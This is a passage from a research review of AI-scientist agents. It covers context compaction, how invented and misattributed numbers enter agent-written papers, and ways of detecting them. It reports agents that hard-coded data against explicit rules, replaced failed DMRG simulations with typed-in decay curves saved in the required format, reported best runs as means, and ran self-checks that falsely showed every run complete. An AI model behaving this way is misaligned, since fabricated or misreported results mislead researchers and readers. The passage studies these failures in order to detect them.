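Saving the full history did not help in the experiments by Salle and colleagues either. In one condition, the scaffold wrote the history to a file before each compaction and gave the agent the file's location. No model's scores improved beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. However, the comparison measured task scores, so a complete history might still help agents follow rules or explain old decisions.

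A short list that the scaffold always puts back into the context works better than a summary alone, at least for rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the scaffold attached to the summary. In the research records, the list contained 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone kept 5%. When a model had to choose between two answers, one of which respected the constraint, it chose that answer 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to guessing, and 96% of the time with the list added.

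This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but the list covers only what the user says. Each research record contained a single user message followed by a long stretch of independent work, so the list would not have recorded a learning rate that the agent chose along the way. *RECAP* uses a simpler safeguard, keeping the original task prompt after every compaction, which also protects the initial rules but not later decisions.

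To get lessons to the agents that need them, Sibyl sorts recurring problems by type and adds selected lessons to those agents' instructions. For example, lessons about experiments go to the agents that plan and run them, and lessons about writing go to the writer and editor. In one project, a pilot ran for 54 minutes before showing that a method meant to save computation instead required 15.2 times as much. The system recorded that a ten-minute check could have caught this, as a lesson for ordering later trials.

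Wang, Xie and colleagues manually searched the system's records and identified eight cases in which a finding changed later work, usually within one round of research and at most three rounds later. They did not count the lessons that had no effect, so the success rate is unknown. They stress that they built the system and the theory together and that the cases do not show that the system outperforms others. The collection of lessons had grown to 416 recurring problems, so the system again has to select what each agent sees.

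*Beyond Compaction* presents a method that removes selected material from the context instead of summarising it, and claims that this lets an agent work indefinitely without losing coherence. This is the developers' own assessment, and the argument in *KVMem* gives a reason to doubt it. Any method that permanently discards information can discard something that later turns out to matter.

### What longer time horizons change

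Trehan and Chopra argue that research takes longer than current models can work reliably. They cite a November 2025 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put this time horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

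The new figure of 16 hours is at least six times the old one, so Trehan and Chopra's number is out of date. Their experiments used even older models, and some of the simpler lapses they saw, such as calling a function with the wrong inputs, may be less common now. But 16 hours is only about two days of human work, and agents complete tasks of that length only half the time. The researchers who reviewed the papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on their questions. The figure also refers to the time a person would need, so it doesn't mean that an agent can run for 16 hours without losing track.

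METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear goal that a program can check. An agent can reach such a goal after forgetting why it chose a method or what it was told not to do, as long as it can find its progress on disk. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did equally well on the tasks with frequent and infrequent compaction, yet its summaries left out more than half of the rules. A longer time horizon is therefore good evidence that agents can finish longer technical tasks, but weak evidence that they will still follow the original plan at the end of a research project.

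## Where do invented and wrong numbers come from?

An agent that has lost track of its files and settings still has to fill in the results table of its paper. Wrong numbers can get into that table in several ways, such as when the agent makes up results or mixes up its files. These errors look alike in print but need different remedies.

### Four kinds of wrong number

Suppose an agent tests a new method for recognising objects in photographs. It runs the method three times with different random seeds and gets accuracies of 70.2%, 71.4% and 72.6%, a mean of 71.4%. Each run trains for 40 epochs. The agent also planned a test on blurred photographs, which crashed, and a test on drawings, which it never started. Its paper then contains four false statements:

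| Statement in the paper | What happened | Kind of wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on drawings was 66.8% | The test never ran, and no file holds a result for it | No source |
| Accuracy on blurred photographs was 64.9% | After the crash, the agent wrote a script that subtracts 6.5 points from the ordinary accuracy and saves the answer as a result | Substitute data |
| Mean accuracy was 72.6% | 72.6% is the best single run, not the mean | Wrong source |
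| Training lasted 50 epochs | The log shows 40 | Contradicted by the log |

The results for drawings and blurred photographs are fabricated, because neither test produced a number. The 72.6% is misattributed. A real run produced it, but the paper presents it as something else. The figure of 50 epochs might come from the original plan, which the agent cut short without correcting the text. The categories overlap, because the log also contradicts a mean of 72.6%.

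Searching the files for each number would miss some of the four errors, because the 72.6% is in the log and the 64.9% is in a results file under the right name. Only someone who reads the script would learn that no photographs were involved.

A number can also match the log and still be wrong. If the test photographs had been among the training photographs, the true mean of 71.4% would also be misleading, but because of a flaw in the experiment rather than in the reporting.

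### Early reports of invented results

Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated The AI Scientist independently of its developers in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), Beel and colleagues found manuscripts with hallucinated numerical results, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. The system's developers had checked the main results table of one paper by v1 against the logs and found that every number matched. Both findings can be true, because one accurate table is weak evidence about the system's other papers.

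*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 201 research topics taken from workshops. For each topic, an agent proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results about 80% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the 80% as a share of the cases that the benchmark's developers inspected, while Lee and colleagues describe it as a share of the coding agents' tasks.

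On either reading, the figure doesn't measure how often agents invent numbers, because it combines invented results with invalid experiments. An experiment can be invalid even if it really ran and the agent copied its result correctly. Both studies also date from 2025, and coding agents have since become much more capable. The studies are good evidence that the problem was serious in early systems, but they don't provide a current rate of fabrication.

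### When a simulation does not work

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics simulations, describes more closely how an agent gets from a failed computation to an invented result. The researchers asked agents to reproduce 30 published papers. Physicists from more than 20 research groups at Peking University chose the papers and first reproduced the results themselves, which gave them working code and correct data for comparison. The agents received only the paper and the task instructions, and had to write the code from scratch, run it, and save the data behind the paper's figures in a set file format.

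Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, with three runs per task. The best combination, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own scaffold, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% on every measure in any task. The agents could usually describe the method, but most failed to turn it into a program that gave the right numbers.

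In several tasks, the failure ended in fabrication, which followed the same three steps:

1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, runs too slowly or does not settle on an answer.
2. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent creates the data with a rough formula, typed-in values or a curve fitted by hand.
3. It saves these data in the required format, so the finished files do not reveal that the simulation failed.

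One example used the *density matrix renormalisation group* (DMRG), a method for calculating the properties of a chain of interacting quantum particles. If each particle has two possible states, a chain of 40 has about a trillion combinations, too many for an ordinary exact calculation. DMRG therefore builds the chain step by step and keeps only the most important combinations each time. After this warm-up, it sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve the selection.

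The agent's program appeared to contain all these parts, but the code for the sweeps only repeated the warm-up, so the improvement never took place. The scripts that made the figures calculated their data from exponential decay formulas, with the decay rates typed into the code, instead of using the simulation's output. The results in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Agents working on this problem also often switched to an exact calculation when they could not get DMRG to work. This is a form of implementation drift, but it gives correct answers for very short chains, and a reader can still use them if the agent reports the switch. The decay formulas, by contrast, don't calculate anything about the particles. An exponential curve may look right to a physicist because many quantities in physics decay this way, but the agent guessed the numbers behind this one.

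#### Why the agent does not simply report the failure

The instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues attribute violations of this rule partly to instruction drift. They think the agent strays from the original rules as it repeatedly writes, runs and repairs code, and eventually does whatever satisfies the required format.

The evidence from Qiu and colleagues also fits another explanation. An agent that must deliver a data file but has no working simulation may break the rule because it finds no permitted way to finish. Repeating the rule should help if the agent has lost it, but an agent under pressure to deliver needs a way to hand in an incomplete result. Qiu and colleagues tested neither remedy. The agents could not see the exact scoring rules, so they were not responding to them. Those rules gave 60% of the weight to accurate data and only 5% to delivering all the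 required files, so made-up data earned very little.

Many of the simulations also failed silently. In a task on electromagnetism, the agent's scripts finished without an error message but produced no data. In another task, the agent left out one step of a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left almost nothing in the period of interest. Without an error message to indicate where to start looking, the agent would have had to notice that the result made no physical sense and work backwards to the mistake.

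The agents rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer or checked intermediate values. They usually accepted faulty output, and in the worst cases they replaced it with fabricated data. When they accepted it, the resulting number agreed with the log but was still wrong. In a nuclear physics task, for example, the agent solved a much simpler equation than the paper required. It got the overall binding energies roughly right, which could have reassured a reader, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against an allowed error of 0.5 million.

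#### How common is this?

Qiu and colleagues do not count the fabrications or name the agent in the DMRG example. They report that fabrication coincided with very inaccurate data, but this may be partly because inaccurate fabrications were easier to spot. The graders had the correct results, so a curve that was wrong by orders of magnitude stood out more than a fabricated curve close to the true one would have. In new research there are no correct results to compare with, so even very inaccurate fabrications may go unnoticed.

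Newer agents seem to hard-code results less often. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found hard-coded results in only two of the 135 submissions, one from an agent running Kimi K3 and one from an agent running GLM-5.3. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with earlier agents, and the judge may have missed some cases. Far more of the submissions contained numbers that contradicted the evidence.

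### Real numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues published the papers, code and result files from all 135 submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used them to trace individual numbers. They took a sample of 256 numbers from 18 submissions, one of which turned out to contain no numbers of the relevant kind. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text or table labels and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could also consult other files. The annotator then chose one of four labels:

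| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting rather than a result, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

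Without the last group, 53 of the 211 reported results lacked support, and 47 of those 53 (89%) were labelled "wrong source". Alfaqeeh and colleagues had deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker could confirm, so they reweighted the sample to represent the papers as a whole. This lowered the "wrong source" share to 81%. Their reweighted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all the results in these papers lacked support.

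Some wrong numbers are real results that the agent recorded but that were mislabeled in the paper. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method (fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one), but the value belonged to the baseline. Another reported averages over three seeds that were actually results from a single seed or, in some places, a different type of error measure. A third gave a model's error as 0.045, which was the standard deviation from a different experiment.

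#### Could the matches be coincidences?

Finding a number in the agent's files is weak evidence that the agent copied it from there, because these projects produce a huge number of results, many of them similar. To test their checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 numbers from the papers and made them false by adding seven to the last decimal place, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590. About 87% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files.

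An invented number of about the right size would therefore usually have a match too. Under the written definition, an annotator could then label it "wrong source" even though the agent never looked at the matching entry. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 50 (94%) had a match somewhere, not much more than the 87% of deliberately false numbers that had one.

The case for misattribution depends on what the matching entries are. If a paper's result for the new method is exactly the baseline's final result on the same measure, the agent probably took it from the wrong line. A match is much less convincing when a paper reports that a quantum circuit needs 1.57 times as many operations and the matching entry is a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few matches were unrelated in this way. However, the files also contain many closely related results, so some of the more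 convincing matches could be chance too.

There is also an error in the other direction, because the six numbers labelled "not found" are not necessarily invented. Some came from earlier publications, and others appear to be calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved. An agent might, for instance, correctly calculate a percentage improvement from two recorded results without saving the calculation. Four in five is therefore a rough estimate of the share that is misattributed, and the remaining fifth should not be read as the share that is fabricated.

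#### From invention to poor record-keeping

If most wrong numbers are misattributions, developers should first check how the agent stores and retrieves its results. An agent may run dozens of experiments, save the results under similar names, and write the paper much later, when the details are no longer in its context window. In Sun and colleagues' system, for example, the writing stage picked the wrong files.

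Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend storing each result under a descriptive name and inserting it into the paper automatically instead of retyping it. They expect this to remove most of the misattributions. It should prevent copying errors, but the agent still has to choose the right entry. Many of the agents already inserted computed values automatically, which doesn't help if the command retrieves the baseline's result for the new method's row. Nobody has yet compared the same agents with and without the recommended system.

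Blaming poor record-keeping also assumes that the errors are accidental. Careless mistakes should make the agent's method look worse about as often as they make it look better. If most of the errors favoured the method, selective reporting would be a more likely explanation than confusion. The labels cannot show which explanation is right because they record where a number came from, not whether it favoured the method. For example, an agent could report the best of three runs as the average by mistake or to improve the result, and the files would look the same in both cases.

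A number can mislead even when it can be traced to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *InnovationEval* (Owen, 2026), in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Better record-keeping would have linked each number to the correct run, but the comparison would still have been unfair.

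#### Limits of the sample

All the numbers come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and they cover only 53 unsupported results. If those results were independent, the unweighted share of 89% would have a confidence interval of about 77% to 96%. The real uncertainty is greater, because results from the same paper tend to share the same problems. The second part of the sample was meant to include every agent, but it lacks one that ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best integrity results.

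The labelling study's sample also leaves out whole numbers, mostly to avoid counts and years, so it misses many false statements about how much work the agent did. For example, the benchmark's judge found papers that claimed 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run only nine. These numbers may come from the plan rather than from another result, in which case better storage of results would not prevent them.

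The annotators were members of the research team and did not know the checker's verdicts. Two of them labelled the same 48 numbers and agreed on 94%, including four labels that the first annotator corrected after a check against the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 stayed the same. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the study may have overstated how many numbers were traceable.

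### Cases in which the numbers held up

Most of the results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled were traceable. In some projects, agents caught errors before they reached the paper. For example, in the two six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the main agent caught all five results that subagents had invented or misreported.

The main agent also checked at least one attractive result of its own. In the project on tabular models, repeating the experiments on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding, but the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. The reversal would have made the paper more positive, so this is good evidence that the agent was not simply looking for positive results. Its code also included a single script for reproducing all the results.

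This doesn't prove that every number in the two papers was right. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for hidden or misrepresented work and did not trace each number, and a baseline's result in the wrong row can look ordinary. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge did check whether a paper's main numbers matched the records, and the agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed about half of those checks. The difference may be due to the main agent's instruction to double-check its subagents' work, or to the closer inspection in *Into the Unknown*.

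*Closing the Empirical Loop* offers weaker reassurance. Its system analysed data from an online experiment with 288 participants and wrote three papers on memory and mental imagery. The system's developers, most of whom work for the company Explore Science, reran one of these studies five more times, each time starting just after the research question was chosen. The analyses differed considerably, but all five led to the same broad conclusions.

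That makes it less likely that the conclusion was an accident of one run, but it doesn't test the numbers in the original paper. The study had found hardly any relationship between the precision of visual memory and spatial reasoning, and a different analysis could reach the same conclusion even if the original tables contained mistakes.

Human experts who reviewed the three papers found inconsistent numbers. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections, an easy mistake to make because 288 people took part but only 277 provided usable data. Another paper was unclear about whether a threshold was the preregistered 70% or the 65% used in the analysis. It also had tables with the word "Negligible" in place of effect sizes. None of these mistakes suggests that the system had invented its data.

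When the developers removed the system's access to its collection of published papers, it made up an average of six references per paper, compared with none when it had access. The full system also checks each reference against a public register of publications. Access to real material and an independent check both make invented references easier to avoid. An agent reporting a new experiment can have the real results, but there is no public register to check them against, only the record that the agent and its scaffold have kept.

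## How can these failures be detected?

Whether somebody can find a failure depends first on what material they have. A person who has only the paper cannot tell that a result belongs to another run, or that the agent tried ten versions and reported one. Researchers use or have tested five kinds of check:

| Check | Material | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own check | The whole project | Mistakes already built into the agent's scripts and lists |
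| Peer review | The paper, sometimes the code | Whatever the paper leaves out |
| LLM judge | The paper, often with its files, and a list of criteria | Faults that no criterion covers |
| Audit of logs and code | The paper, the code and the record of all runs | Steps that nobody recorded |
| Tracing numbers | The numbers in the paper and the result files | Faults in the experiments behind the numbers |

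The categories overlap, because a language model can review a paper, grade it against a list or audit its logs.

### Checks by the agent itself

An agent's own checks can miss large gaps, even when it can open every file in its project. In one case from *Into the Unknown*, an agent had planned to test four families of functions with one parameter set to 6 and again with it set to 7, but its launch script included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the script's own list of runs. The program could therefore detect a run that had crashed but not one that the script had left out. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete and no missing outputs, although four planned runs had never started.

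The agent derived the check from the thing it was supposed to check, so both contained the same mistake. A list made this way can reveal items that were lost later, but not items that were missing from the start. If the agent had taken its list from the plan, the program would have reported 41 of 45.

A check can also test the wrong thing. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had acknowledged that its method missed the scientist's targets. It later checked that its experimental records were complete, but complete records do not show whether the method works.

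Someone other than the agent probably has to write the list of requirements before the work starts and then check the work against it. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had such a list, but in most of the runs that the researchers examined, they still checked their own work too leniently and did not compare it with the list.

### What a peer reviewer can see

Peer reviewers are independent of the agent, but they usually see only the paper and spend a few hours on it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the NeurIPS conference tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line. Conferences also match papers to reviewers automatically, so the reviewer may not be a specialist. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half the variation in scores was subjective.

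Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is sound, even when people wrote it. The AI Scientist's workshop paper scored above the acceptance threshold despite a large overlap between its training and test data. The developers found the overlap by examining the code.

Reviewers are better at judging whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, because the argument is in the paper. The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents had only the finished PDF but raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Its objections included that a fixed list of words might measure topic rather than verbosity, and that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not show that no such statistic could work.

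Some numerical errors can also be detected from the paper alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two tests from psychology that predate AI scientists. GRIM looks for averages that are impossible given the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average multiplied by 20 must be a whole number. An average of 3.47 would make the total 69.4, so it cannot be right. Statcheck recalculates p-values (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) from the other statistics in the paper. In a check of about 250,000 p-values reported by human researchers, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

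Such tests are easy to run and need no cooperation from the system's developer, but they only detect numbers that conflict with each other. If an agent reports the best of three runs as the average, the tests miss it, because the number is possible and nothing in the paper contradicts it.

### How much logs and code help

Luo and colleagues compared how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detects problems from a paper alone and from the paper together with its logs and code. They tested it on the four practices from their earlier experiments: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results by their test scores. For each practice, they assembled 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the problem and half without. They gave the model rules on what to look for, and it output yes or no for each project.

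| Problem | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: found | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

"Found" is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged. When the auditor saw only the paper, it flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often, so it did little better than guessing.

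*Accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right, rose from 51% to 74% with logs and code. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the projects were faulty.

The *F1 score* doesn't count sound projects that the auditor correctly clears. It combines *recall*, the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, with *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. An auditor that does well on only one of the two gets a low F1. Given 100 faulty and 100 sound projects, the auditor with logs and code flags about 78 of the faulty ones and 30 of the sound ones. Its recall is therefore 78%, and its precision is 78 out of 108, or 72%. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, which gives 0.75. When the auditor had only the paper, its F1 was 0.48.

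Logs and code helped the auditor most in detecting leaked data, because the fault is in the program that splits the data. For selection by test score, the false alarms hardly changed, but the auditor found twice as many real cases because the logs contain the runs that the paper leaves out.

The remaining false alarms would be a serious problem if few papers were faulty. If 10 of 100 papers were faulty, this auditor would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. If 80 were faulty, it would find about 63 and wrongly flag only 6. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the logs, and a stronger one when the fault is more common.

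The experiment may not predict how an audit would work in practice. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own output, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For leaked data, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may be harder or easier to detect than planted ones. The auditor also knew which fault to look for in each set, while a real auditor has to consider many more. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, might do better with the same files.

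Auditors can find only what the logs contain. Logs that the scaffold records automatically are more useful than notes that the agent writes, because the agent can leave out failed runs. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code for every paper by an AI scientist.

### Tracing a number to its source

Even with all the files, an auditor has to connect the numbers in the paper to the runs that produced them. The simplest method is to search the result files for each number, but this works badly because misattributed numbers are in the files too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it, the search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, most of which were misattributed.

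They therefore built a program that also checks whether the number is in the right place. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works in four steps:

1. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, together with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, the column header and the caption.
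2. It looks for the same value, allowing for rounding, in the files that the experiments wrote. It excludes the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside long lists of raw data.
3. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry, such as the entry's name and the name of its file. The more words they share, the higher the score.
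4. It repeats the comparison with ten *decoys*, false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the number only if its score reaches a set threshold and no decoy scores as high.

The score in the third step is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the two texts together and B is the number of words in the paper's text. Suppose the paper's text has 16 words and the entry has 4. If they share three, the score is 3 ÷ √(17 × 16), or 0.18. If they share two, it is 2 ÷ √(18 × 16), which is just under the threshold of 0.12. Dividing by the total length lowers the scores of long, general descriptions, which would share a few words with almost any text.

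Two of the labelled numbers show how this works. One paper reported that the "half-chain entropy", a measure of how strongly the two halves of a quantum system are linked, rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, no decoy matched it, and the program certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods. This value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match, a setting in a configuration file, scored 0.11. The program did not certify the number, and the human annotator had also labelled it as coming from the wrong source.

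Comparing words and adding decoys protect against different errors. Comparing words raised the share of accepted numbers that were actually traceable from 77% to 92%, and adding decoys did not raise it further. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the program on deliberately falsified values, the decoys cut the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoys matter most if an agent invents a number close to real ones.

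#### What a missing certificate means

The program certified 85 of the 211 results the annotators labelled, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The sample deliberately included many certified numbers, but in the papers as a whole, the program certifies only about 23% of numbers.

For 1,000 reported results, this means about 230 certificates, of which roughly 210 are right and 20 wrong. The other 770 results have no certificate. In the two samples that the annotators labelled, 57% and 72% of the uncertified results were traceable, so about 440 to 555 of the 770 are sound. Rejecting every uncertified result would therefore discard more sound results than unsound ones.

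The program misses sound results for three reasons. When a sentence reports several numbers, many of its words describe numbers other than the one being checked, which lowers the score. In a dense grid of similar results, a decoy often matches a neighbouring entry just as well. Sometimes a log line shares more words with the paper than the correct entry does.

A language model can help with the remainder. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same text and candidate entries that the annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The program accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Among numbers not used to tune any method, both accepted 52 as traceable, and 51 of those were in fact traceable. A practical procedure is to accept the numbers that both methods accept and have a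 person check the rest.

Even a correct certificate shows only where a number came from. In the previous section's example, an agent subtracted 6.5 points from an ordinary accuracy and saved the answer as the result for blurred photographs. This program would probably certify that number, because the file has the right name and the right value. It would not check the false claim of 50 training epochs, because it skips whole numbers. Rerunning the agent's script would only repeat the subtraction, so someone has to read the code to find the invented result.

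### Can an LLM judge be trusted?

*Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and the same model powered the agent that came first. Language models can recognise and prefer their own output, so this result needs support from other evidence.

The benchmark's developers first compared the judge with human scientists. They asked scientists who had written the original papers to comment on three anonymous AI-written follow-ups each, then split the comments into separate points. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its goal. It reproduced 104 of the 133 major weaknesses (78%) that the scientists would have raised as reviewers, and 35 of their 73 points (48%) on scientific quality and impact. For example, the judge praised one paper for comparing its method with several earlier ones. The scientist did not dispute the comparisons but complained that they did not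 explain why the new method took the form it did.

These figures show that the judge notices many of the faults that scientists notice, but they do not show how often it fails sound work, since a judge that failed every submission would also agree with most criticisms. The scientists were also asked about the papers themselves, not whether the papers matched the logs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether the judge was right that 114 of the 135 submissions lacked integrity.

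#### A judge from another company

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again, with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30, and seven of the eight disagreements were submissions that only Claude passed. Yet they put the companies in the same order. The table gives the average share of integrity criteria that submissions failed:

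| Agents from | Failed, according to GPT-6 Astra | Failed, according to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

A judge from Anthropic also found OpenAI's agents the cleanest. The program for tracing numbers, which doesn't use a language model, certified 76% of the results by the agent on GPT-6 Astra (based on only four submissions) and 63% of those by the agent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven. OpenAI's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from a judge favouring its own company.

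Claude might have favoured Anthropic's agents in turn, since their failure rate fell by the most percentage points. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the failure rate of OpenAI's agents could have fallen by at most 3.5 points. In relative terms, it fell more than that of Anthropic's agents.

The pass rate is less certain than the order. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not settle the disagreements by hand, so it is not known which judge was more accurate. Verdicts can also change when a judge grades the same submission again. When the benchmark's developers had each judge grade 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra reached the same verdict on integrity every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 69.2%. Claude was more consistent on individual criteria, but a single changed answer can decide whether a submission passes. Claude graded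 most of the 30 submissions in the comparison only once, so some of its extra passes may be noise. It also marked significantly fewer individual criteria as failed overall, which suggests that it was more lenient as well.

A judge can also miss problems because it checks too few results. GPT-6 Astra rated the agent on Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as the one on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tracing program certified only 14% of the Opus agent's results. On average, only two or three of the judge's criteria per submission concerned the source of numbers, and these covered a few main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the Opus agent reported its main results correctly and was less careful with the others. They examined 14 of its uncertified numbers, too few to confirm this, and found that some were sound and others were in no file.

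#### Asking the same model again

A developer might instead have the model that wrote the paper review it in a new session, without the history that could make it defend its earlier choices. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports tests of this on 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. A reviewer in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for one in the original session. The difference was not statistically significant, and both scores are poor. A second round of review made the results worse because false alarms rose by 62%. Song cites the explanation that the model repeats and strengthens its own mistaken judgements instead of gaining a new perspective.

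The reviewers in those tests didn't have an AI scientist's logs, so their scores may not apply to an audit of a whole project. But the scores suggest that a new session is a weak substitute for a different reviewer. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Song's work also indicates that a different model can find errors the same model misses, though the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. So a weak model from another company isn't necessarily a better reviewer than a strong one from the same company.

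### What to ask for, and what it costs

A reader of an agent-written paper should first ask which run produced each of the main numbers. The answer should name a file and an entry, since "the number is in the outputs" is true of most wrong numbers as well. Further requests follow from the failures that a paper can hide:

- the original plan, dated before the first run, with any later changes, to reveal dropped experiments;
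- the automatic record of all runs, including those that the paper does not use, to reveal selection;
- the code that produced the main results, to reveal invented data and leaks between training and test sets;
- the number of other papers or complete attempts that the system produced on the same question, because a developer can submit many and mention only the best.

These records will often be missing or inadequate, as they were in nearly all submissions to *Into the Unknown*. The reader then has no way to check the result, although it may still be correct.

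The agent's check of its own work takes little more than the model's running time. Peer review takes a person a few hours, or days if a specialist examines the work as closely as the reviewers for Kirgis and colleagues did. Of the three outside AI reviewing tools in that study, two were free and the third cost $60 per review. The tools did not agree with each other, so a favourable review from one is weak evidence that the work is sound.

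Grading the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 63 hours of computer time, or 28 minutes each, which added only about 3% to the 1,943 hours spent producing them. The work before grading was more laborious, because scientists had to specify what each paper should contain and correct the lists of criteria line by line, and a reader with a single paper on a new question has no such list.

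An audit needs storage as well as a capable auditor. The tracing program has no model fees, but it could not process 33 of the 135 submissions. Sixteen exceeded a 10-gigabyte storage limit, 15 ran past a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, and two failed for other reasons. The submissions it did check contained an average of 147 numbers each. At 23% coverage, a person would have to check the remaining 113 or so, which would take almost four hours per paper at two minutes per number.

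Few readers will spend that long on every paper, so it makes sense to start with the one or two numbers the main claim depends on, trace them to the run that produced them, read the code behind them, and then check the log for other runs of the same experiment.

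## Do the failures come from the models or from the scaffold?

Anyone who builds an AI scientist system can change its scaffold, but usually only the company that trained the model can change the model, so it matters which one causes a failure. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. If the failure disappears when a different model runs in the same scaffold, a better model is enough to fix it, and if it disappears when the same model runs in a different scaffold, better software is enough. A failure may be fixable either way.

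If a failure persists when researchers change the model and when they change the scaffold, it may be common to all the models and scaffolds they tried, or it may come from the task. For instance, an agent that has to hand in a paper will write one whether or not it has found anything. Comparisons can also mislead because a scaffold may suit one model and not another, and because most comparisons count completed tasks, which is weak evidence of whether the agent reported its work truthfully.

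### The case for the model

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, attributes the failures to the models. It analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, combining three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) with two scaffolds.

In four of the domains, the agent carries out a known workflow, such as simulating how a material melts or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, determine which metal ions are in a solution, or work out the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls in between.

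Agents did much better on the workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% at placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, but no more than 28% on the hardest version of the ion problem.

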